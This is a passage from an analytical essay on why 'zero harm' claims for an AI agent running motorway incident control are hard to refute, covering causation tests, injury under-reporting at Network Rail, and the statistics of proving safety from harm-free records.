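In practice, the two approaches therefore differ in how an operator must respond to the kind of death everyone had expected. If an early reopening led to a fatal collision, an operator that had judged this risk tolerable would have to check that its estimate still held and that no reasonably practicable precaution had become available. If both were true, it could leave the agent's rules unchanged. An operator committed to zero harm as a design principle would have to keep looking for a way to prevent another death.

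## What would show a zero-harm claim to be false

"This agent will never cause harm" is a universal claim, because it covers every command the agent will ever give. One harmful command would make it false, but no number of safe days can prove it true, since the agent might cause harm tomorrow. Karl Popper built his account of science on this asymmetry in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), and called a claim falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. In practice, whoever makes the zero-harm claim can explain away almost any crash, even though by Popper's standard a single crash could refute it.

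### Why one crash rarely settles it

The argument that zero-harm claims escape refutation has five premises and a conclusion:

1. An injury can refute the claim only if the claim's maker defined harm in advance.
2. An injury can refute a claim about an agent only if investigators can trace it to the agent.
3. An injury can refute the claim only if the claim has a date.
4. Outsiders will learn of the injury only if someone other than the claim's maker holds the records.
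5. A bare promise of "zero harm" meets none of these conditions.
6. Therefore, in practice, no injury will refute it.

Everyone agrees that death is a harm, but deaths are rare, and most of the evidence about safety comes from lesser injuries, where definitions matter a great deal. Under the British injury-reporting regulations known as RIDDOR, Network Rail, which owns and maintains most of Britain's railway, had to report any accident that left a worker unable to do their full normal duties for more than three consecutive days. Some managers misapplied this legal definition by not reporting injuries to workers who came back early on light duties. They should have reported them, according to the *Independent review of RIDDOR reporting by Network Rail and its contractors* (2011) from the Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB), an industry body, because the rule depended on what the workers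 were capable of, not on whether they had turned up.

An operator could avoid the question of cause by promising that nobody will die on its motorway, whoever is to blame. That promise is easier to refute, but it concerns the motorway rather than the agent, and no sensible supplier would make it. A better objection to the second premise is that statisticians can measure an agent's effect without tracing any single crash, by comparing casualties with and without it, though this is slow. For example, National Highways is trying to find out whether its smart motorway action plan reduced the number and duration of stops in live lanes. The pandemic and the roadworks for new emergency areas disrupted the data, and ORR expects no firm conclusions before 2028, and possibly none then. A supplier could replace an agent's software many times before getting a result like that.

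A claim that the agent will never cause harm needs no deadline, because the first harm refutes it. A promise to reach zero harm does need one, because otherwise the operator can answer after any year with deaths that zero is still to come. National Highways has been able to give that answer since its ambition lost its date. A claim that the agent will never cause harm must instead specify which versions of the model it covers. Otherwise, the supplier can update the model after a crash and say that the new version has a clean record.

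Outsiders sometimes learn the truth even when the organisation making the claim holds the records. Staff leak documents, companies confess, and the police keep their own files on serious crashes. Network Rail held its own injury data, but the regulator still noticed that something was wrong. The premise is therefore too strong, because it is enough that someone else can check the organisation's records against information it doesn't control. Even that may be difficult in the case of the control-room agent, because the police will record a fatal crash, but perhaps only the motorway operator's logs will show that the agent had reopened the lane 40 seconds earlier.

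Many defenders of zero would reject this argument because they think an aspiration is meant to motivate people, not to be tested. Zwetsloot, Leka and Kines (2017), in *Vision Zero*, describe zero at work as a process rather than a target, and think critics who treat it as a target have misunderstood it. Sherratt and Dainty, in *Responses to the Vision Zero Articles*, reply that the same defenders believe all accidents are preventable, so they should welcome a target of zero. If they don't want one, why put a number in the name? Sherratt and Dainty suggest calling it "Innovative Safety" instead.

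Defenders of zero harm as an aspiration are right that an aspiration need not be falsifiable. But an operator that treats zero harm as an aspiration cannot also offer it as a reason to trust the agent. Whether a zero target motivates people is also a factual question. Sherratt (2014), in *Exploring 'Zero Target' safety programmes in the UK construction industry*, suggests that it may strengthen some workers' commitment to safety while others lose interest because they think the goal is unattainable.

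### Two tests of cause

Even with complete records, people can disagree about which injuries an agent caused. Investigators can apply two tests. Under the but-for test, the agent caused the injury if nobody would have been hurt without its commands, had everything else stayed the same. Under the usual-operator test, the injury counts against the agent only if a trained operator with the same screens, cameras and telephones would probably have avoided it.

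| Case | But for the agent | Worse than the usual operator |
|---|---|---|
| A diversion, then a crash on a side road | Agent caused it | Agent did not cause it |
| A missed closure after the radar failed to detect a car | Agent did not cause it | Agent caused it, if an operator would have found the car another way |
| A human override that made things worse | Agent caused it | Depends on whether the comparison covers the agent alone or the agent and operator together |
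| A crash that the agent prevented | Agent deserves credit | Agent deserves credit only if an operator would have acted too late |

In the diversion case, a lorry catches fire on the motorway. The agent closes the carriageway and sends traffic along the signed diversion route, where a diverted driver hits a cyclist. Without the closure, that driver would have stayed on the motorway, so the agent caused the injury under the but-for test. A human operator would have closed the same carriageway and used the same route, so the injury does not count against the agent under the usual-operator test.

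Neither answer is satisfactory. Under the but-for test, any agent that closes roads will sooner or later cause a death, because it diverts thousands of drivers and some of them will crash. Under the usual-operator test, nobody is responsible for a bad diversion route if human operators always used it. The two tests would give the same result if the agent had picked a route that operators avoid, such as a lane past a school.

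The missed closure gives the opposite result. A car stops in lane one at 2 a.m., the radar produces no alert, the agent does nothing, and a lorry hits the car. The agent gave no commands that could be removed, so it passes the but-for test, but an operator might have done better. On the M1 between junctions 13 and 16, the radar detected only 76 per cent of stopped vehicles in the 2025 tests, according to ORR. An experienced operator might know about this weak stretch and check its cameras more often, or overhear a colleague taking a call from a passing driver. But the operator might also have relied on the radar, or found the camera out of order, and then the agent would pass both tests.

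English courts avoid part of this problem by choosing a different comparison. In *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital* (1969), a hospital doctor declined to see a night watchman who had drunk tea containing arsenic, and the man died. The court found that he would have died even if the doctor had treated him properly. A similar test for the agent would compare what happened that night with what would have happened if a Red X had appeared promptly. By that test, the agent would have caused the lorry crash even though it never received an alert. That seems harsh, and the blame might belong to whoever connected the agent to a single source of information.

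In the override case, the agent closes lane one for a broken-down van and sends a traffic officer. After the van has gone, the operator sees a long queue and what looks like an empty lane, decides that the agent is being too cautious, and reopens the lane. A car hits the officer, who is picking up debris out of the camera's view. The officer would not have been there without the agent's commands, so the injury counts against the agent under the but-for test, which is a rather absurd result. The agent gave the same commands a good operator would have given, so by that comparison it did nothing wrong.

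However, an operator who had sent the officer out personally would probably have remembered it. If the agent handled the incident without telling anyone that an officer was in the lane, the agent and operator together did worse than an operator working alone. Investigators may not reach this conclusion. Between 1999 and 2006, investigators attributed 96 per cent of US aviation accidents largely to the flight crew, and in 81 per cent they reported people as the only cause, according to figures in Dekker, Long and Wybo (2015), *Zero vision and a Western salvation narrative*. If road investigators have the same habit, they will attribute the officer's injury to operator error, and it will not count against the agent.

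In the last case, nobody is hurt and nobody files a report. The agent sets a Red X 30 seconds after a car stops, and a minute later a lorry driver sees the signal and moves over. If the lorry would otherwise have hit the car, the agent prevented a crash under the but-for test. Under the usual-operator test, it did so only if an operator would have taken more than 90 seconds to close the lane. A supplier may be tempted to use the but-for test when it advertises the crashes its agent prevented and the usual-operator test when somebody dies, so the motorway operator has good reason to choose one test in advance.

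A single harm caused by the agent disproves the claim that it never causes harm, however many crashes it prevents. If the agent causes one death in a year and prevents three, the claim is false, even though the road is safer with the agent than without it. To take credit for the three lives, the supplier has to claim instead that the agent prevents more harm than it causes.

### What targets do to the records

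The people who record injuries are often those the records would embarrass. In April 2010 the rail regulator noticed that Network Rail was reporting about as many lost-time injuries (those that kept workers from their normal duties for more than three days) as major injuries such as broken bones. The regulator would have expected at least twice as many lost-time injuries as major ones, because lesser injuries normally outnumber serious ones.

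RSSB found that the ratio of lost-time injuries to major injuries fell from about 3:1 in 2005 to about 1:1 five years later. Over the same period, the number of less serious injuries, which the company did not have to report to the regulator, rose from 14 to 18 per major injury. If work had simply become safer, both ratios should have moved in roughly the same way. The pattern makes more sense if people were recording lost-time injuries as something milder, or not at all.

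Assuming that the true ratio was between 2.7:1 and 3:1, RSSB estimated that Network Rail's maintenance and projects divisions had left 500 to 600 lost-time injuries unreported in five years, or roughly 40 per cent of the total. Network Rail's own review of individual cases found only 76 unreported injuries across the whole company. The company said that old records lacked detail and that it could no longer follow up with the people involved. Most of the missing injuries are therefore inferred from the assumed ratio, and a lower ratio would give a smaller number. The construction industry's ratio was about 2:1, though construction firms probably under-report as well. The best evidence for RSSB's estimate is that the ratio quickly rose to 2.7:1 after Network Rail reminded staff of the rules in the summer of 2010, and the work is unlikely to have suddenly become more dangerous.

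According to RSSB, most of the under-reporting was deliberate and came from real and perceived pressure. Network Rail had set numerical safety targets, ranked parts of the business in league tables and written injury rates into contracts. The health and safety magazine SHP noted that contractors believed they would get less work if they reported a lost-time injury. RSSB found no evidence that directors had manipulated the figures, and did not think bonuses were a significant cause. The directors had believed the falling accident rate and credited it to better equipment and working practices.

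RSSB blamed the combination of targets and company culture, and did not think numerical targets always have this effect. It did not test whether a target of zero is worse than any other number. It is plausible that zero is worse, because a single reported injury means missing the target, whereas a company with a target of 50 can report an injury and still meet it. Two years later, Arup's *Review of Safety Data, 2012-13* (2013) found very well developed reporting arrangements at all six rail contractors its team visited. This suggests the problem can be fixed, although good arrangements don't prove that workers use them.

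The missing injuries had much less effect on Network Rail's estimate of overall risk. Including them would have raised its weighted measure of harm, in which deaths count for far more than lost-time injuries, by about 5.5 per cent in 2009/10. A claim of zero injuries is much more sensitive to missing data, because leaving out a single injury can make a false claim look true.

Rewards for low injury counts can make concealment worse. Dekker and colleagues describe a safety manager for a construction contractor at a US power utility, who went to prison for six and a half years for lying about injuries between 2004 and 2006. His employer had collected $2.5 million in safety bonuses while more than 80 injuries, including broken bones and torn ligaments, were missing from the records or entered late. At a food warehouse with 150 workers, everyone received a prize, such as a $50 gift certificate,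 for each month without a reported injury. Management later made anyone who reported one wear a fluorescent orange vest for a week. These are individual cases, so they don't establish how often incentives lead to hidden injuries.

### Do zero policies make things worse?

The main evidence that zero policies make sites more dangerous is Sherratt and Dainty's 2017 comparison of building contractors. Neucom's *Observations on Zero Harm, and the Management of Health & Safety* (2020) reports the figures. The comparison covered 20 of Britain's largest contractors over four years. The nine whose websites stated a zero policy recorded four deaths and 214 major injuries. The other 11 recorded no deaths and 135 major injuries. This came to about seven cases per billion pounds of turnover for firms with a zero policy and six for the rest.

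The difference is small, and going by these rounded rates, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large about one time in six. Turnover is also a rough substitute for hours worked, because a billion pounds of tunnelling exposes workers to different dangers from a billion pounds of office fitting. The study can't show whether zero policies cause under-reporting, since deaths and major injuries are the hardest to hide. If firms with zero policies did conceal some major injuries, the real gap would be wider than the one Sherratt and Dainty found. They advise caution about the result.

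Neucom, a firm of accident investigators that favours a suitably defined zero policy, fairly objects that a website shows what a company says, not what happens on its sites. But Neucom also infers that three of the four deaths were at Laing O'Rourke, whose board had signed up to a zero programme. It argues that the company belongs in the other group because it had not really put the programme into practice, partly citing safety failures that came to light after the deaths. If fatal failures show that a company's zero policy was not genuine, no death can count against zero policies.

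Zwetsloot and colleagues run a similar risk. They argue that critics wrongly assume companies can pursue zero only through more procedures, stricter control of workers, or falsified figures. In the studies they cite, companies committed to zero gave workers more say and put more emphasis on learning than other firms with strong safety records. Zwetsloot and colleagues classify economic incentives and a strong focus on incident rates as inappropriate uses of zero. Avoiding both is sensible, but if every company that hides injuries is judged to have used zero inappropriately, hidden injuries can never count as evidence against the policy.

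The evidence Zwetsloot and colleagues cite is also more mixed than they suggest. One study they use to counter the charge that aiming for zero is punitive is Twaalfhoven and Kortleven's *The corporate quest for zero accidents* (2016), a case study at the steelmaker Tata. It found that several managers insisted on punishing unsafe behaviour, and that the ambition to eliminate accidents seemed partly to encourage this. Zwetsloot and colleagues also present a New Zealand aluminium smelter as a success, but Sherratt and Dainty point out that the smelter did treat zero as a goal, and that it relied on the standard hierarchy of controls, in which a company removes a hazard if it can and uses protective equipment as a last resort.

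Dekker, in an article that Sherratt and Dainty summarise, argues that researchers have not separated the effect of a zero policy from everything else a company does for safety. This is probably the strongest point in the debate, and it counts against both sides, because researchers who can't isolate the policy's benefits can't isolate its harms either. A more direct test would be to sort companies by their practices before looking at their injury figures, then compare the ratio of lost-time to major injuries before and after each adopted a zero policy. A sharp fall in the ratio, with no similar fall at other companies, would suggest that injuries were going unreported.

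### Four claims that evidence could refute

A motorway operator can replace the slogan with narrower claims. The four below use invented figures. They are weaker than a zero-harm claim, because all of them could be true in a year when people die on the road, but outsiders could check whether they are true.

The simplest falsifiable claim is that the agent will never carry out a particular forbidden action, such as "In 2027, no lane will reopen on the agent's command without a traffic officer's report that it is clear." The claim covers a set period, and nobody has to trace an injury to the agent, because reopening the lane without that report is itself the breach. One such reopening in the log would refute the claim. The log should come from the overhead signals rather than from the agent, and the regulator should receive a copy that the operator cannot edit. If the agent tries to reopen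 the lane and another mechanism blocks the command, the claim is still true, though the operator should want to know why the agent tried.

The operator can also set a limit on the rate of harm: "There will be no more than ten crashes causing death or serious injury per 100,000 closures, on the closed stretch, its approach or the diversion route, while the closure is in force." Every such crash counts, whatever caused it, so the cyclist on the side road is included and the operator need not choose between the two tests of cause. Neither one crash nor 12 in 100,000 closures would refute this claim. If the true rate were exactly ten and crashes happened independently, there would be 12 or more about 30 per cent of the time, and 18 or more less than 2 per cent of the time. The operator could therefore agree in advance that 18 or more crashes would refute the claim. A low count over a short period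 would support it only weakly.

A maximum detection time would cover the missed closure: "Whenever a vehicle stops in a live lane, the agent will detect it within two minutes." National Highways' existing target for its radar is an average, so the radar can meet it despite some long delays. If the radar detects nine vehicles in five seconds each and a tenth in 155 seconds, the average is 20 seconds, which meets the target. The average also leaves out any vehicle the radar never detects, because that vehicle has no detection time. Under the two-minute claim, a vehicle the agent never detects has to count as a failure. The agent's own records won't show these failures, so someone must check for them another way, for example by stopping test vehicles or checking recovery firms' records.

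The claim should also apply to each stretch of road separately. The radar met its national targets in 2025, but ORR found that 13 of the 75 results for individual stretches fell short. With radar that misses about one vehicle in seven, the two-minute claim would probably be false unless cameras and phone calls revealed enough of the missed vehicles in time. An operator unwilling to make the claim would at least know what it had to improve.

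Finally, the operator can commit the agent to stop when something specific happens: "If the agent loses its camera feed for 30 seconds, it will leave every Red X in place, give no further commands and alert an operator within ten seconds." Testers can check this without waiting for an accident, by disconnecting a camera and timing the response. An outsider must be able to observe the trigger, so "if the agent becomes unsafe" would not work.

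The company can accept a similar duty. National Highways took about eleven months to announce its speed camera fault. If it had promised to suspend enforcement within a week of learning about such a fault, anyone who later saw the records could have identified the day it broke that promise. The operator must also plan for what happens after the agent stops. One person working at 2 a.m. could have to take over several open incidents at once, so the commitment should specify how many staff will be on duty and how quickly they must take control.

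## What a harm-free record proves

A harm-free record can put an upper limit on how often a system causes harm, but it cannot show that the rate is zero. After n actions that could have hurt someone but didn't, an observer can be 95 per cent confident that the chance of harm per action is below about 3/n. The control-room agent would need about 15 years without harm to support a limit of one in a million per action.

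### Three over n

If each of the agent's actions has the same small chance p of causing harm, and the outcome of one action doesn't affect the next, the chance that n actions in a row are all safe is (1 − p)^n. An agent that causes harm once in 1,000 actions has a 90 per cent chance of completing 100 actions safely, but only a 5 per cent chance of completing 3,000. A clean record of 3,000 actions is therefore good evidence that the true rate of harm is lower than one in 1,000.

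The general rule comes from setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so np is about 3 and p is about 3/n. For 99 per cent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

The 95 per cent confidence level means that if the true rate were above 3/n, fewer than one agent in 20 would produce a record this clean. The probability that the rate is below 3/n is not necessarily 95 per cent, because it also depends on how likely a rate that low was before the test.

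Suppose the control-room agent makes 200,000 interventions a year, counting every closure, reopening, speed limit, message and patrol. It would take 15 years to reach the 3 million safe interventions needed to support a limit of one harm per million interventions. An agent at that limit would hurt someone once every five years on average, and 15 years without harm would only just let the operator rule out an agent that dangerous.

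If the agent causes one harm, the limit rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and the operator needs nearly 24 years instead of 15. The operator can't avoid this by restarting the count after the harm. The rule also depends on every harm being recorded. If the records missed 40 per cent of injuries, as RSSB estimated for lost-time injuries at Network Rail's maintenance and projects divisions, a clean record would support a limit of only 5/n, and the operator would need 25 years instead of 15.

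### Counting casualties on a whole network

A national road network produces evidence much faster than one agent does. Traffic on England's strategic roads came to 96.9 billion vehicle miles in 2024, according to ORR, and 1,931 people were killed or seriously injured (KSI). A year without a single KSI would clearly show that the roads had become far safer. But an underlying average of three a year, or 75 over 25 years, would still produce a clean year about 5 per cent of the time. Ruling out an average of even one a year at the same 5 per cent level would take three clean years in a row.

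Today's counts pose the opposite problem, because they are high enough for chance to hide real changes. The counts here are ORR's, but the margins of error are calculated from them using the Poisson distribution, which assumes independent events. Chance typically moves such a count by about its square root, which for 1,931 is 44. The difference between two years typically varies by about 62, because both counts vary. A change has to be roughly twice that size, about 120 people or 6 per cent, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. A real improvement of 6 per cent would produce a drop that large only about half the time.

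The rise of 23 KSIs between 2023 and 2024 is therefore no evidence that the roads became more dangerous. Deaths rose by a larger percentage, 9 per cent, from 198 to 215, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in about four years out of ten.

The real margins are wider because one crash can injure several people, so casualties aren't independent. In 2024 there were 9,750 casualties of all severities in 6,495 collisions, or 1.5 per collision. If deaths and serious injuries cluster as much as that, the smallest detectable change rises from 6 per cent to nearly 8 per cent. National Highways' target for 2031, a cut of 7.5 per cent, is a little easier to detect because the baseline is a three-year average, but still not far above what chance could produce.

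Workplace injury rates are usually based on much smaller numbers. National Highways' own staff had 10 reportable incidents in 2024–25, and their rate fell from 0.07 to 0.06 per 100,000 hours. Its contractors had 30, and their rate rose from 0.07 to 0.09. A count of 10 is compatible with a true average from about 5 to 18, and a count of 30 with one from about 20 to 43. Either change could be due to chance, although the company consulted its suppliers in response to the contractors' increases.

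In *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (2021), Matthew Hallowell and colleagues studied the total recordable incident rate (TRIR), the standard American measure of injuries per 200,000 hours worked. Using 17 years of records covering more than three trillion hours, they attributed 96 to 98 per cent of the variation in the rate to chance, which means a company that pays bonuses for a lower rate is mostly rewarding luck. They also found no discernible association between the rate and deaths.

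Injury counts are still useful. Chance variation shrinks over hundreds of millions of hours, and a company can learn from each injury whatever the rate. But a motorway operator couldn't compare the safety of two control rooms, one with the agent and one without, by checking which had fewer injuries last year.

### Why testing alone falls short

Butler and Finelli worked through this problem for NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a requirement of no more than one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, which implies an average of ten billion hours between failures. Testing one copy of the software until it failed would take more than a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

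Fixing faults as they appear would take too long to meet the requirement. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which testers removed bugs from six programs one at a time, and extrapolated the fall in the failure rate. For one program to meet the requirement, testers would have had to remove 23 bugs, and the last would have taken about 340,000 years to appear.

They found an exception for systems that receive inputs infrequently. Flight-control software handles ten or more inputs a second, so testers can't run it much faster than real life. If a system receives one input a day and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, the million years of testing would take 16 months. The control-room agent acts only about 23 times an hour, so if a simulated intervention takes one minute, testing could also run faster than real life, and 100 copies could complete 3 million interventions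 in three weeks. But someone must judge whether each response was right, and the result applies to real roads only if the simulated incidents match the real ones in kind and frequency.

Industrial standards require failure rates in the same range. IEC 61508, the main international standard for safety-related electronic systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function that operates continuously or is needed more than once a year, each level is a range of dangerous failures per hour. Applying the 3/n rule to the highest failure rate in each range gives the testing time needed to demonstrate each level.

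| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time on one copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 34,000 years |

Functions that act less often, such as an emergency shutdown, are rated by failures per demand instead of per hour. SIL 1 then needs only 30 failure-free demands and SIL 4 needs 30,000, which testers can manage. The control-room agent is on the hourly scale. At 23 interventions an hour, its limit of one harm in a million interventions allows one harm every 44,000 hours, which is too often even for SIL 1. The standard also counts dangerous failures that hurt nobody, so the limit falls even further short of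 SIL 1 than this figure suggests. Because testing can't demonstrate the higher levels on the hourly scale, IEC 61508 also specifies how engineers should design and check the software.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by imagining an observer who starts with no opinion about the software and sees it run for a time t₀ without failing. For this observer, the chance that it will run for a further time t without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t), which is one half when t equals t₀. After 15 harm-free years, such an observer would give only even odds that the agent's next 15 years would also be harm-free.

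An observer with a good reason to trust the software could be more optimistic, but most of the confidence would come from that reason. Littlewood and Strigini consider someone who wants even odds that the software will run for a million hours without failure, but is willing to test it for only 1,000 hours. That person must already be almost that confident before the test begins.

A supplier's reputation is limited evidence that its next agent will be safe. If nobody knew anything about a development method beforehand, and it has succeeded in all n of its uses, the chance that it will succeed again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A supplier that has produced five safe agents would therefore have a 6 in 7 chance of producing a sixth. This estimate assumes that the new agent is much like the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

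The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report on self-driving cars for the research organisation RAND. It starts from the American road death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the cars' death rate were 20 per cent below the human one, the fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles, taking about 500 years, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

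In a message to a system safety mailing list, *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, Bishop (2016) suggested counting crashes instead of deaths. Seat belts and airbags, which driverless cars will still have, stop most crashes from killing anyone. Crashes are so much more common than deaths that about a million miles would be enough, which 100 cars could cover in a year at 10,000 miles each.

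The same approach would help the motorway operator. At 20,000 reopenings a year, it would take 75 years to support a limit of one collision in 500,000 reopenings, but only 18 months to support a limit of one premature reopening in 10,000, whether or not anyone is hit. However, the approach works only if the ratio of mistakes to injuries is known and stays the same. Human operators might reopen a lane too early mostly when a bit of debris is left in it, while the agent might do so mostly when an officer is standing in it. The agent could then kill more people even if it made fewer mistakes.

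### Waymo's record

Ten years after Kalra and Paddock's report, Waymo has driven almost the distance they calculated. The driverless taxi company, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, the largest data set of its kind. Its cars were in roughly 180 injury crashes, while human drivers would have been in more than 1,000 over the same distance in the same areas. This 82 per cent difference is too large to be explained by chance.

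The choice of comparison could still distort the result. Waymo increases the human injury figures to allow for the roughly one-third of injury crashes that are not reported to police, and adjusts them to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The comparison leaves out freeways. It also uses the average human driver as its benchmark, whereas British law would compare a self-driving vehicle with a careful and competent human driver.

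*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found a similar result over fewer miles. The institute, which American insurers fund, reviewed crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. Results by city ranged from 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small. The institute could calculate rates only for Waymo because other companies don't publish their mileage.

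There is much less evidence on deaths. Waymo counts fatal and serious-injury crashes together, and reports 95 per cent fewer of them than human drivers would have had, or 55 fewer. That implies about three such crashes instead of 58. This is strong evidence that the cars avoid severe crashes, and it would be surprising if they didn't also prevent deaths. But none, some or all of the three crashes could have been fatal. If none were, the record would support an upper limit of about 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, close to the national death rate that Kalra and Paddock used. If all three were, the observed rate would itself be about 1.1. Some severe crashes may also be missing, because Waymo leaves a crash out of this category when it can't obtain the police report in time.

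A record of zero serious crashes is stronger evidence of safety in cities where human drivers would have had more of them. Waymo lists 100 per cent fewer serious crashes in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Human drivers would have had about ten in Los Angeles, so a zero there is very unlikely to be luck. They would have had between three and four in Austin. In Atlanta they would have had about 1.9 on average, which means they would also have recorded zero about 15 per cent of the time.

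Waymo could gather this evidence because it runs many copies of the same system at once. Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million miles to the end of March, so the fleet added about 50 million in three months. At that pace it would cover Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles in under a year and a half, instead of the 12.5 years they expected from 100 cars. Their main point still holds, because most of Waymo's miles already exposed paying passengers and other road users to whatever risk there was.

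A control-room agent has no fleet, because one copy serves a whole network and running a second on the same roads wouldn't create more breakdowns to handle. If 50 road operators around the world used the same agent, they could collect 3 million interventions in under four months. But they would all have to run the same version, and how it handles a closure in Norway in January is only partial evidence of how it would handle one in Kent in July. Waymo could also compare its record with public crash statistics, while a control room may have nothing equivalent.

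### What earlier evidence can buy

Engineers inspect a safety system's design and test its parts before it goes live, and it seems wasteful to ignore that work when assessing the system. Ordinary Bayesian statistics can include it, but assessors must first assign a probability to every possible failure rate. They rarely know enough to do this, and when failures are rare, the numbers they invent to fill the gaps can determine the answer.

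Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this problem. Researchers including Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao, Peter Bishop and Andrey Povyakalo developed it over many years. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as "I am 90 per cent confident that the failure rate is below this goal". Many sets of beliefs fit that statement, and the method uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion.

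Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied it to Kalra and Paddock's question and assumed that developers had aimed for cars 100 times safer than human drivers. An assessor who was already 90 per cent confident that the developers had succeeded would need 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million, to be 95 per cent confident that the cars were at least as safe as human drivers. An assessor who was only 10 per cent confident would need 476 million.

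For a system with no failures in n actions, the calculation is short. Call the engineers' goal ε, the prior confidence that they have met it θ, and the limit that the assessor wants to support p. The confidence that the true rate is below p is then at least

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

Suppose the control-room agent's developers aimed for one harm in 100 million interventions, and the operator is 90 per cent confident that they achieved it. Imagine 1,000 agents with equally good evidence. In the least favourable case, 900 only just meet the goal, and the other 100 are only just worse than one harm in a million interventions, which makes them as hard as possible to catch. After 755,000 interventions, 893 of the good agents and 47 of the bad ones still have clean records, so an agent with a clean record has a 95 per cent chance of being good. The operator reaches that confidence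 in less than four years instead of 15.

With prior confidence of 50 per cent, the wait is about 15 years, much the same as under the 3/n rule. With 10 per cent, it is 26 years. With 95 per cent, the operator wouldn't need a record, because it would have the required confidence on the first day. The shorter wait with 90 per cent is only as justified as the evidence for that prior confidence, which a supplier in a hurry has a strong incentive to overstate.

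Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the number on what proportion of similar systems that passed similar checks later turned out to be as good as intended. Some of this history exists for nuclear protection systems, but almost none exists for language-model agents in control rooms. For cars, they would place much of the prior confidence in simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional means, rather than in the machine-learning software. An operator could try the same with a simple mechanism that blocks the agent's dangerous commands.

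Under this method, if the only prior evidence concerns a goal of one in 100 million, no amount of safe operation will support a stricter claim. The method also requires much more operation from systems that do cause harm. In one example with 43 deaths, Zhao and colleagues' method required 79 billion miles to support a claim for which Kalra and Paddock's approach required about 5 billion. This is because, in the least favourable case, any car that meets the goal is close to perfect. Such a car would hardly ever kill anyone, so the deaths are strong evidence that the car does not meet the goal.

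### When the assumptions fail

All of these calculations assume that each of the agent's actions has the same, independent chance of causing harm. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes a mailing-list message in which Strigini defends Kalra and Paddock's conclusion but notes that it assumes the system and its use don't change. A control-room agent and the way it is used are both likely to change before long.

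The agent's actions are also not fully independent. It may close a lane, lower the speed limit, send a patrol and reopen the lane, all based on one camera image. If it has misread the image, all four commands are wrong. At four commands per incident, 200,000 interventions a year come from 50,000 incidents. In the extreme case where the commands in an incident always succeed or fail together, the agent needs 3 million incidents rather than 3 million interventions, which takes 60 years instead of 15. The actual time will be somewhere between the two, and the operator can avoid most of the problem by counting incidents from the start.

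A harm-free record is evidence only about the situations it covers. If 3,000 of the agent's 3 million safe interventions took place in dense fog, the record supports an upper limit on the chance of harm per intervention of one in a million overall, but only one in 1,000 in fog. *CUBICS* (2026), a proposed method for assessing machine-learning components, therefore estimates a separate failure probability for each kind of situation. Separate estimates are less misleading than one overall figure, but each rests on less data.

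The risk can also change while the agent stays the same. If more drivers ignore the Red X now that the 154 faulty cameras are out of use, each closure protects people less, and the earlier record understates the current risk. The calculation doesn't cover attacks, because an attacker doesn't choose messages at random.

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied software that decides whether to intervene in a self-driving car's plans. The software can fail by intervening needlessly or by failing to intervene, which is usually worse. They showed that when logs record that a failure occurred but not which kind, an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when trying to use the data conservatively. A control-room log that lists "12 errors" has the same flaw if it doesn't separate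 needless closures from missed ones.

It can also be hard to tell whether an action was right. As Salako and Muhammad point out, a safe outcome after a car brakes doesn't show that the car needed to brake. The same is true when a lane is closed and nobody is hurt.

Software updates are the biggest problem, because suppliers replace language models often. If the agent gets a new model every three months, each model makes about 50,000 interventions before its replacement. A clean record for one model alone supports an upper limit of only about one harm per 17,000 interventions, or 12 harms a year.

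An update should restart the count whenever it could change what the agent does. A new language model certainly could, as could a reworded instruction, a new tool or wider permissions, but a different colour scheme on the maintenance page could not. An outside company that hosts the model might replace it without the operator noticing, and the operator then couldn't say which agent its record describes. To prevent this, the operator needs a contract that fixes the version.

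Repairs count as updates too. If the agent hurts somebody and the supplier fixes the fault, the supplier may want to remove that injury from the record and keep all the safe interventions. It shouldn't, Littlewood and Strigini explain, because a fix can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse that fault could be. The only way they saw to gain confidence in the fix was to run the software for a long time without a failure.

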